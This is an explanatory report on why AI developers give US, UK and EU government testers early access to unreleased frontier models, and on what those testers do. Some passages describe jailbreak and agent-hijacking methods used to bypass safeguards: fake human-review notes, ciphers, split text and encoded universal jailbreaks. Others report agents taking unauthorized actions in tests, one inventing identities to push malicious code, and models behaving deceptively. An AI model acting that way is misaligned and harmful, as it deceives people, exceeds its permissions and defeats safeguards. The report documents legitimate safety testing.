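# Why AI developers give some governments early access to unreleased models

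## What early government access is and who has it

Early government access is the practice of letting a government body examine an AI model before the developer releases it. It mostly applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The practice took shape around an international AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading developers, now give early access to testing bodies in the United States and Britain, though no law in either country requires them to.

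Giving governments early access has drawbacks for developers. Testing takes up engineers' time just before a launch, officials may find faults that the company doesn't want made public, and each additional party with access makes a leak more likely. Companies can decline, and some have, so their reasons for agreeing and for choosing particular governments need explaining. Developers might want technical help from government experts, goodwill from regulators, influence over laws still being written, or government contracts. They might also fear what officials could do to a company that refused.

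### Three government bodies and their powers

In the United States, unreleased models are tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or impose fines. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* says companies work with it "on a voluntary basis". Executive Order 14409 asks companies to show the government their most cyber-capable models before release, but participation remains voluntary. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

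Besides testing models, CAISI is charged with representing American interests abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is therefore partly an advocate for the developers whose models it tests. By October 2026 the body was using its newest name, the one in that page's title, but its known agreements with developers all predate the change. That month the administration was planning to move three of the body's senior officials to the White House, bringing an already close body closer to the president's staff, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

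Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the government's science and technology department. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in early 2025. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that by October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) notes that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. It has no legal power to compel access either, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on the companies' goodwill. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator that could compel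 access and set conditions for release, according to *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (MLex, 2026). The government has neither promised legislation nor ruled it out.

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, does have legal authority to obtain access to models. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and 高 (2026) lists them in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it where necessary (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the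 Office can evaluate models before release and that the Commission can also restrict their access to the market.

It is unclear how much testing will follow. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Requesting information falls well short of testing an unreleased model.

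### What testers receive and what they do with it

In 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had already released with open weights. Anybody could download and run it, so CAISI needed no one's permission, and the assessment was not early access. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, decide who may use their unreleased models, when, and in what form.

The version a government tests often differs from the one customers later get. Commercial models have safeguards. They are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers scan questions and answers and block suspicious ones. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with these safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They do this because a security agency wants to know what the model could do for someone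 who bypassed the safeguards or stole the model, and a tester who asks a well-protected model for help with a cyberattack learns mainly that the safeguards work.

UK AISI works in a similar way. In 122 cyber test runs between July 25 and 28, 2026, it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and let the models reach the internet, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In 10 of the runs the models, working as agents that carry out tasks on their own, took 19 unauthorized actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos agent invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. Customers do not use the models in this condition, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they give an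 idea of the risk a developer takes when it lends an unguarded model to officials who are free to publish.

Some developers share more than the model itself. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI reported on voluntary work with both CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen the companies' safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* connects this work with an earlier British account of the "deep system access" that developers had provided. Such access can include internal documents on how the safeguards work, so testers have much less to guess.

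The testers use this access to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. CAISI's cyber evaluations cover finding vulnerabilities in software, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) and automating longer stretches of an attack. Its biological and chemical evaluations include predicting and designing molecules. The staff also attack the models with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). UK AISI also tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as loss of control, in which people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. Narayan described this work to MPs on July 8, 2026, according to the transcript, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

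The findings go to the developer, who may fix the problems, and to the government's own security agencies. CAISI convenes an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts give feedback on evaluations and sometimes take part in them. UK AISI passes what it learns to the National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies so they can protect critical infrastructure. Early access therefore gives a government some weeks' notice of what attackers may soon be able to do, even if the developer changes nothing.

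The testers often work in a hurry on a model that is still changing. At the July hearing, the MP Charlie Maynard pointed out that UK AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail, but he did not address either example.

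The testers also cannot stop a release. When Maynard put this to Narayan, the minister agreed, saying "We cannot stop those models", and added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either. If UK AISI finds something alarming in an American model, it can tell the company, warn its own government and publish, but the company decides what happens next.

Critics have blamed early testing for failures it may have had no chance to prevent. Westminster Brief reports that in May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that UK AISI's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images. Two months earlier, in an answer about Grok, Narayan had declined to say which models the institute had been able to test (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The public record does not show whether testers missed the problem,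 reported it without effect, or never had access to the model.

### From the White House commitments to the agreements of May 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. One was to have their own staff and outside experts test their models before release. No government testing body existed yet to receive the models.

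At the Bletchley summit that November, governments and developers agreed on testing models before release, and Britain had just set up what is now the AI Security Institute to do it. By the spring of 2024 the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment, and it reported "real engagement from the leading companies" in an early account of its work. However, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science and technology committee found that the institute had not gained access to some developers' models, and it asked the next government to name any company that had refused. A company could agree to testing at a summit and then withhold its model without penalty, so something other than the Bletchley agreement must explain why developers cooperated in later years.

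OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, on August 29, 2024. These were the first formal American agreements. The institute would receive major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also research safety risks and ways to reduce them jointly with the companies, and it planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest improvements to them. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

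On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary in the new Trump administration, renamed the institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from its title, but testing continued. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", MeriTalk reported.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for evaluating models before release, assessing them afterward, and conducting joint research. They also support information sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and allow testing in classified environments. They are flexible so that CAISI can respond to rapid advances in AI. The announcement mentions no penalty for a company that withholds a model and no right for CAISI to delay one.

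CAISI had by then also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which terms changed. Its 2024 announcement was about safety research, with the British as partners. The 2026 announcement is about national security and "the state of international AI competition", and it does not mention Britain or use the word "safety". OpenAI and Anthropic may have had different reasons for staying than for joining.

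By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. Others may have covered models already on the market, and NIST does not break the total down by company, so the figure does not show how often any one developer gave CAISI access to a model before its release.

### Which developers share with which governments

It is fairly clear which companies give the US government early access, because CAISI names the companies it signs with, but the British record is less clear. In January 2026, Narayan was asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. He declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July he told the Business and Trade Committee that the institute had evaluated all the recent core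 frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. A Reuters report by Sandle lists the same three companies and "others". The OECD includes Meta among the developers whose models UK AISI evaluates, but doesn't distinguish tests before release from tests after it.

| Developer | CAISI (United States) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreement since August 2024 | Yes | Not confirmed |
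| Anthropic | Agreement since August 2024 | Yes, but not for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Google DeepMind | Agreement since May 2026 | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Microsoft | Agreement since May 2026 | Unclear | Not confirmed |
| xAI | Agreement since May 2026 | Government declines to say | Not confirmed |
| Meta | Not in the 2024 or 2026 announcements | Tested, perhaps only after release | Not confirmed |

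*Early access as of December 2026. An agreement with CAISI provides for early access; it does not prove that the developer has shared every model.*

Britain's early access has already been interrupted once. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Access resumed after 17 days. When pressed on whether it would last, Narayan said that a country dependent on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

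The best evidence for the European column is indirect. Narayan told the committee in July that Britain was the only country outside the United States able to evaluate the closed models of all three leading developers before release. He also said he knew of no country outside the United States that had such access because a statute required it. He was a minister defending his own policy, the European Union is not a country, and the EU AI Office gained its powers only weeks later. Still, no public evidence since then shows a developer giving the Office an unreleased model to test.

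Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have set up bodies similar to UK AISI. If Narayan is right, a government can have a testing institute and still have to wait for a model's public release. The two institutes with the most early access have no power to compel developers, and the only body with that power has no confirmed early access.

### How to infer a motive

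Outsiders cannot observe why a company agreed to share a model, so they have to infer its motives from what it says, what it asks for in return, which governments it chooses, and what it does when a reward or a threat changes. An observation supports a motive only to the extent that it would be less likely without that motive. Almost any AI company would praise cooperation with government, whatever its reasons, so such praise is very weak evidence of its motives.

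Statements are more credible when they are specific enough for someone to check. For example, a developer that credits government testers with finding a flaw can describe the flaw and the repair. Credibility also depends on who is speaking. MLex reported that Oliver Ilott, then director of UK AISI, told a standards summit that developers submitted their models because they wanted to have problems highlighted. Ilott had observed the developers closely, but his institute depended on their cooperation, so he was unlikely to say publicly that they did it for publicity.

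Lobbying letters, consultation responses and contract bids show what a company wants from a government, but they do not by themselves show that it is giving early access in exchange. A developer may want both relief from some regulation and government testing of its model without trading one for the other. The evidence of a trade is stronger when the company itself links the two, for instance by offering voluntary testing as an alternative to a rule it opposes.

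The three bodies differ enough to allow a rough comparison. Britain had skilled testers and no leverage over the American companies, yet they gave it early access. Narayan credits this to "state capacity", meaning the institute's expertise rather than regulation, which fits the idea that developers want technical help. The EU AI Office was not their first choice by August 2026, but this is only weak evidence that fear of penalties wasn't their main motive. Companies may be least willing to volunteer evidence to a body that can fine them, so fear of penalties could produce early access or prevent it. There are also only three cases, and Britain hosted the first summit, shares a language with the developers and is a close intelligence partner of the United States. Any of these might have mattered more than the skill of its testers.

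How developers act when circumstances change is usually the best evidence of why they give governments early access, provided that not too much changes at once. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, when California legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). The companies may have wanted to make the bill look unnecessary, but the institute was also new that year and could hardly have signed much earlier, so the date fits both explanations. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 is clearer evidence. The company did not submit the model to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's testers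 were as skilled as they had been before the summer. As far as outsiders can tell, the change was in what the US government wanted, so a wish for technical help cannot explain the decision.

People within a company may support the same agreement for different reasons. A security researcher may want the testers' bug reports, while a colleague in the policy department wants something to cite at the next hearing. The chief executive who signs it may be hoping for a government contract, or may see no good way to refuse. It makes more sense to ask which reasons could disappear without ending the arrangement than to look for a single reason. The events of 2025 come close to testing this. The administration changed, the testing body lost "safety" from its name, and the commerce secretary disowned much of its original purpose, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept sharing models. Their participation evidently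 didn't depend on attachment to the Biden administration's safety program. They may have valued the testing itself, or they may have wanted to stay on good terms with whoever was in office.

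## Technical help and regulatory goodwill

OpenAI and Anthropic say they value the testing itself because governments have national security expertise that companies lack. Each company published an account of its work with CAISI and UK AISI on September 12, 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling (working out who might attack a system and how). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar list but adds metrology, the science of measurement. OpenAI has also cited this government expertise in arguing that the federal government, not the states, should lead the testing of advanced models.

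Microsoft went further in May 2026, when it announced agreements with both institutes. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by such bodies and the agencies they work with. If that is right, no private testing firm could replace the government in this work. Microsoft cited no results in support because the agreements were new. It also did not say whether UK AISI would receive its models before release.

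### What governments know that companies don't

Microsoft's claim is most convincing for nuclear weapons. A company can hire virologists and hackers, but the details of nuclear weapon design are secret, and its engineers can't easily tell which questions about nuclear physics are dangerous. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse its model Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic runs the classifier on Claude traffic and reports that it seems to work well in real conversations. But the company could have accepted NNSA's help with the classifier without showing any government a model before release.

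At first, British testers could use secret knowledge only indirectly. They ran their tests on the companies' own computers and agreed not to enter classified information, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In return, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that testers could ask about a harmless virus, since a model that can design advanced experiments with one can do the same with a dangerous virus. Someone with access to secrets may choose better stand-ins than an outsider, but a good academic virologist could probably do much of this work. CAISI's newer agreements allow classified testing, which should make the government's own knowledge more useful.

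TIME reported that UK AISI had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute also had £100 million of public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. Even if its team knew few secrets, developers were getting help they might otherwise have had to pay for. That gave them a simple reason to cooperate, though none of the three companies mentions it.

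### What the testers found

Anthropic let both institutes attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to stop jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The testers found they could completely bypass an early version by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers also disguised requests with ciphers and substituted characters, and split harmful text into pieces that looked innocent. Anthropic improved its detection in response.

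The most serious problem was a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests. The testers encoded their exchanges with the model so that the filters didn't recognize them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks, because a patch would have stopped only that one. The testers later built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into another universal one, which Anthropic was still using to improve its defenses when it published its account.

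In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities, which it first thought attackers couldn't exploit because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

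UK AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, by attacking them. From May to August 2025 the two teams met about once a week, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, correct how it enforced its policies, or train its classifiers further. The testers also found settings that let malicious inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have caught and banned a real attacker who tried it.

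These accounts are specific enough that the institutes could have contradicted them, and neither institute did. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to both accounts, and NIST attributes the improvements to CAISI's research and evaluations. But the companies wrote the accounts themselves, and neither company lists a finding it decided not to act on. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the vulnerability reports led to a fix.

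The accounts also do more to explain why developers work with government testers than why they give them early access. CAISI had seen ChatGPT Agent before its release and learned how it was built, but CAISI attacked the released product, so customers could already have been exposed to the flaws it found. OpenAI did not tie UK AISI's biological work to a single launch, and wrote that continuing collaboration can be more valuable than one-off tests before release. Anthropic's case for early access is stronger, because the institutes tested prototypes of its filters before any customer or attacker had encountered them.

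In an early test, UK AISI examined Google's Gemini Ultra before launch and found no significant new risks, according to two of TIME's sources. The time that the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak later rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, Computer Weekly reported, although they eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Government findings may have contributed to this improvement, but developers also did a great deal of other testing, including more than 5,000 hours on OpenAI's biological safeguards.

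### Regulatory goodwill

Regulatory goodwill is the trust and leniency a company hopes to earn from officials by cooperating. An official who trusts a developer might believe its explanation of an incident, give it time to correct a fault before opening an investigation, or ask its opinion of a draft rule. The company doesn't know which of these favors it will need, and officials haven't promised any of them.

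Besides goodwill among officials, developers want a good reputation with the public. OpenAI wrote that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems", and Microsoft also hoped for public confidence. The technology writer Schwartz, in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI*, thought that a government "stamp of approval" would help OpenAI with trust, and that the company wouldn't want its rivals to get one first. A company that shares models to impress customers would be expected to publicize the tests. Google's behavior over Gemini Ultra doesn't fit this explanation well, because the public learned of the British test from TIME's anonymous sources in January 2025. The test could still have earned Google goodwill among British officials, who had known about it all along.

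In a bargain, the company gives access in return for a specific concession, such as relief from state AI laws, and either side can complain if the other doesn't deliver. A company that gives access in the hope of goodwill has no grounds for complaint if officials give it nothing in return.

### When cooperation is evidence of good intent

Officials who reward cooperation could be fooled. Developers who intend to fix dangerous faults even when it costs them money may offer early access, but so may developers who only want to look as if they do. According to signaling theory in economics, cooperation is evidence of good intent only if it would hurt an insincere company more than a sincere one.

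Suppose that either company gains V from goodwill, and that the sincere company loses c by giving early access while the insincere company loses C. If c < V < C, only the sincere company takes part, so officials can treat participation as a sign of sincerity. If c and C are both smaller than V, both companies take part, and officials who thought that half of all developers were sincere should still think so afterward. A larger loss doesn't help officials tell the companies apart if it is the same for both. Officials learn how much the companies want goodwill, but not what they intend to do about a dangerous model.

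A developer that gives early access loses time, some secrecy and perhaps some control over what testers publish. In principle, it could also lose the right to release its model. The important question is how much greater each of these losses would be for a developer with something to hide.

The time a developer spends helping government testers is a poor guide to its sincerity. During critical phases, Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers, and OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI. Work like this takes a lot of time whether or not the developer is sincere. An insincere company could also spend less time on it by sending its model late and answering questions slowly. NIST mentioned no minimum testing period when it announced the May 2026 agreements, so doing this would break no published term.

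How much a company lets testers see is better evidence of its intentions than whether it takes part in testing. OpenAI gave UK AISI unguarded models, internal documents and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) of the models that monitor for misuse, and it switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A developer whose safeguards were mostly for show would have had good reason to refuse, because the testers would have found out.

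Developers have kept some secrets for reasons that have little to do with sincerity. In 2023 the British government asked for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. TIME reported that the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others. Officials soon found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and dropped the request. A careful developer has at least as much reason to protect its weights as a careless one, so officials could infer little about the companies' sincerity from the refusal.

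A developer with bad safeguards would lose the most if testers were free to publish their findings, but testers have often been discreet. TIME reported that UK AISI, citing security and intellectual property, often didn't publish its results or disclose whether companies had acted on them. It was more open in 2026, after Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release. Within a week, UK AISI published a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to CEPA, a Washington research institute. The warning can't have embarrassed Anthropic much, because the company had already called the model dangerous.

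Giving testers the power to block a launch would best distinguish developers that plan to fix a dangerous model before release from those that plan to sell it anyway. The latter might lose the launch altogether, while the former would lose much less. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has this power. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) compares the British arrangement to testing new drugs by the manufacturer's own standards, with no regulator able to refuse approval.

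Early access is fairly good evidence of a developer's intent when the developer lets a government inspect its safeguards, but weak evidence when it only provides a model for a few days. Refusing access may be more revealing. Five American developers had agreements with CAISI by May 2026, so officials could reasonably wonder what a company without one was hiding. A developer might sign an agreement just to avoid that suspicion.

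### Choosing testers, giving them time and using their findings

A company that wants technical help should pick the most skilled testers, give them enough time and act on what they find. If it wants goodwill instead, it should pick the officials with the most power over it, and a token test is enough as long as those officials know the company took part.

Technical skill seems to have helped Britain's institute get early access. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, told Perrigo in 2024 that the institute was the best single place to have a model evaluated across a range of frontier risks. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that officials said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, has since said that developers keep working with it because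 its evaluations are rigorous and reproducible. The institute is praising itself here, but its budget and recruits make the explanation believable.

Technical skill is a weaker explanation for the American agreements of August 2024. The American institute had much less funding than the British one, which OpenAI and Anthropic could already turn to for testing, and President Biden's memorandum telling it to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations didn't come until October. The companies may have expected the American institute to improve, or to give them a way into other agencies with classified knowledge. But it also belonged to the government with the most power over them, so a company seeking goodwill had reason to work with it. Anthropic again seems to have given more weight to power than to skill in September 2026, when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI.

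Outsiders could judge these choices better if developers published their criteria. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) called companies' decisions about who gets access "ad hoc" and "opaque". It noted that OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not define a trusted party.

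Developers have allowed varying amounts of time for testing. OpenAI worked with UK AISI for about three months in 2025, through two product launches. In 2026, the institute had to rush its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company might well allow too little time because it mainly wants credit for taking part, or because it wants the testers' help but is unwilling to delay a launch while racing a rival to market.

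The best evidence that the companies wanted technical help is how they used the findings. Anthropic responded to the universal jailbreak by restructuring its safeguards. Patching that jailbreak would have been less work, and the company could still have truthfully told officials that it had responded. The restructuring makes sense mainly if Anthropic wanted to stop similar attacks. A company can both use a finding and advertise it, and Anthropic lists testing by CAISI and UK AISI in its public account of how it meets its voluntary commitments.

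### The access that developers promised Britain

The British government secured a promise of early access before the institute that was to benefit from it existed. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each of them to agree to give his government access to new models before release. In June he announced that they would provide "early or priority access". TIME reported that his officials had negotiated that wording with the companies but not the technical details, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it meant. The dispute over model weights followed. *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that details were still scarce when Sunak announced early access again at Bletchley that November.

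In April 2024 Politico reported that developers had largely failed to provide the access. In May the Ada Lovelace Institute, citing recent press reports, wrote that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI their latest models before release. Google may have been the exception, given the test of Gemini Ultra. The lack of access doesn't necessarily contradict the institute's own report of "real engagement" that spring, since a company can meet with testers for months without giving them a model.

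Access improved after that. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases, as both companies confirmed in their launch documents. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch. A few months later OpenAI began the biological work described above and gave the institute much deeper access.

Developers' desire for technical help could explain both why access was slow to start and why it later improved. In early 2024 UK AISI was a few months old and had few results, so developers had no strong reason to put up with the trouble of testing. They became more willing as it hired good people and produced useful work. A desire for goodwill could also explain the slow start, since the companies had already gained some by promising access in front of the prime minister and lost little by delaying.

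Developers may also have started to cooperate more because they expected a law and wanted to be on good terms with those who would write it. Labour won the British election in the summer of 2024 after promising binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. But the government still had not introduced such a law when OpenAI gave the institute its deepest access in 2025. If the prospect of regulation had been the main reason for cooperating, the companies should have become less willing as the delay went on. They cooperated more instead, which is easier to explain if they had found the testers useful.

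### The White House commitments

Promises to American officials had a similar weakness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the eight commitments introduced in July 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

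The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with the individual scores they describe. Companies also did badly on giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, averaging 34%.

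Wang and colleagues credited only two of 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with sharing information with the government, based on their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The other 14 had published nothing that met the researchers' standard. But all 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces.

The researchers counted only what companies had made public, so they were bound to find less evidence on matters that companies keep quiet. The scores are therefore not enough to conclude that companies keep the promises customers notice and neglect the rest. A developer may protect its weights very well and have sound reasons not to describe how. Google scored zero for sharing information with the government, although it had let UK AISI test Gemini Ultra before launch.

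The study is more useful for showing how little a company had to do, beyond signing, to earn goodwill from officials. The White House had not set up any way to check whether the companies kept their word, or any penalty if they didn't. Early access is harder to fake, at least to the officials involved, because a testing body knows whether it has received a model. By granting it, OpenAI and Anthropic did something more convincing than most of the other signatories, whatever their motives.

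### Whether officials returned the goodwill

British officials treated the companies gently. TIME reported that they concluded from the dispute over weights that keeping developers friendly mattered more than pressing them, and Irving said the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies. Its reluctance to publish results may have been partly a favor to them. But UK AISI needed the companies' goodwill and had no regulatory power over them, so it could not offer them leniency as a regulator could.

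American officials used such power in the summer of 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On October 14 it sent both companies civil subpoenas more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. It asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

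OpenAI and Anthropic had been sharing models with the government under formal agreements for at least as long as any other American developer. If early access earned a company leniency from federal regulators, they should have been among the last to be investigated. Meta, which has no announced CAISI agreement, was not known to have received a subpoena by then, although the FTC planned to send more.

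There are several reasons not to give this too much weight. The FTC is separate from CAISI, the testing body in the Commerce Department, and lawyers who look for misleading claims to consumers have little reason to care whether a company helped CAISI. The FTC was also responding to serious events, since unreleased models had hacked websites and behaved deceptively in tests. Walker (2026) pointed out in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that some of those incidents had gone undisclosed. Officials who felt a company had kept such things from them might not trust it, however many models it had shared. Nobody knows how the FTC would have treated the two companies if they had never cooperated. It might have acted sooner or asked for more.

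The case does suggest that goodwill earned from one part of a government helps little with another, even when the two are closely connected. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which deals with AI across the administration. In the filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Companies make such warnings as gloomy as they can, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but a company that was counting on leniency would be unlikely to include this one.

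## Shaping and preempting legislation

A developer that can't count on leniency from officials might use early access to try to influence the laws they enforce. It could cite voluntary testing as a reason not to pass a law at all. It could ask legislators to write the law so that sharing models with the government automatically counts as compliance. Or it could offer access in return for preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

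People also say that a company "preempts" a law when it convinces legislators that the law is unnecessary and so avoids the rules altogether. Federal preemption, by contrast, usually replaces state rules with national ones, which may be weaker or stricter.

### When volunteering pays

In the 1990s, when many companies were promising to cut pollution voluntarily, economists studied how companies head off laws. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modeled bargaining between a regulator and a polluter who both know a law might pass. The polluter agrees to some cleanup because the law could cost it more. The result can be better or worse for the environment than no agreement, depending partly on how likely the law is and which side has more bargaining power.

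A company deciding whether to give early access can make a similar calculation. Suppose access costs it A and the law would cost it L. The law has a chance p of passing if the company refuses access and a lower chance q if it agrees. Refusing costs the company pL on average, and agreeing costs it A + qL. It should agree if A < (p − q)L.

In an invented example, the law would cost the company 100 and access would cost it 10. If access lowers the law's chances from 40% to 20%, the company spends 10 to save 20 on average. If the law would be worth 60 to the public, the public loses 12 on average when those chances are halved. It gains overall only if the access itself is worth more than 12, for instance because testers find dangerous flaws that the company then fixes.

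If the law had only a 5% chance of passing without access, access could save the company at most 5, less than the 10 it costs. A wish to avoid legislation should therefore matter most when an expensive law is likely to pass and legislators are open to persuasion.

The other two strategies reduce the law's cost rather than its chance of passing. If the chance stays at 40% but access counts as partial compliance and cuts the law's cost from 100 to 50, the company's expected cost again falls by 20. With preemption, the company saves the difference between the cost of the state laws and the cost of the federal law.

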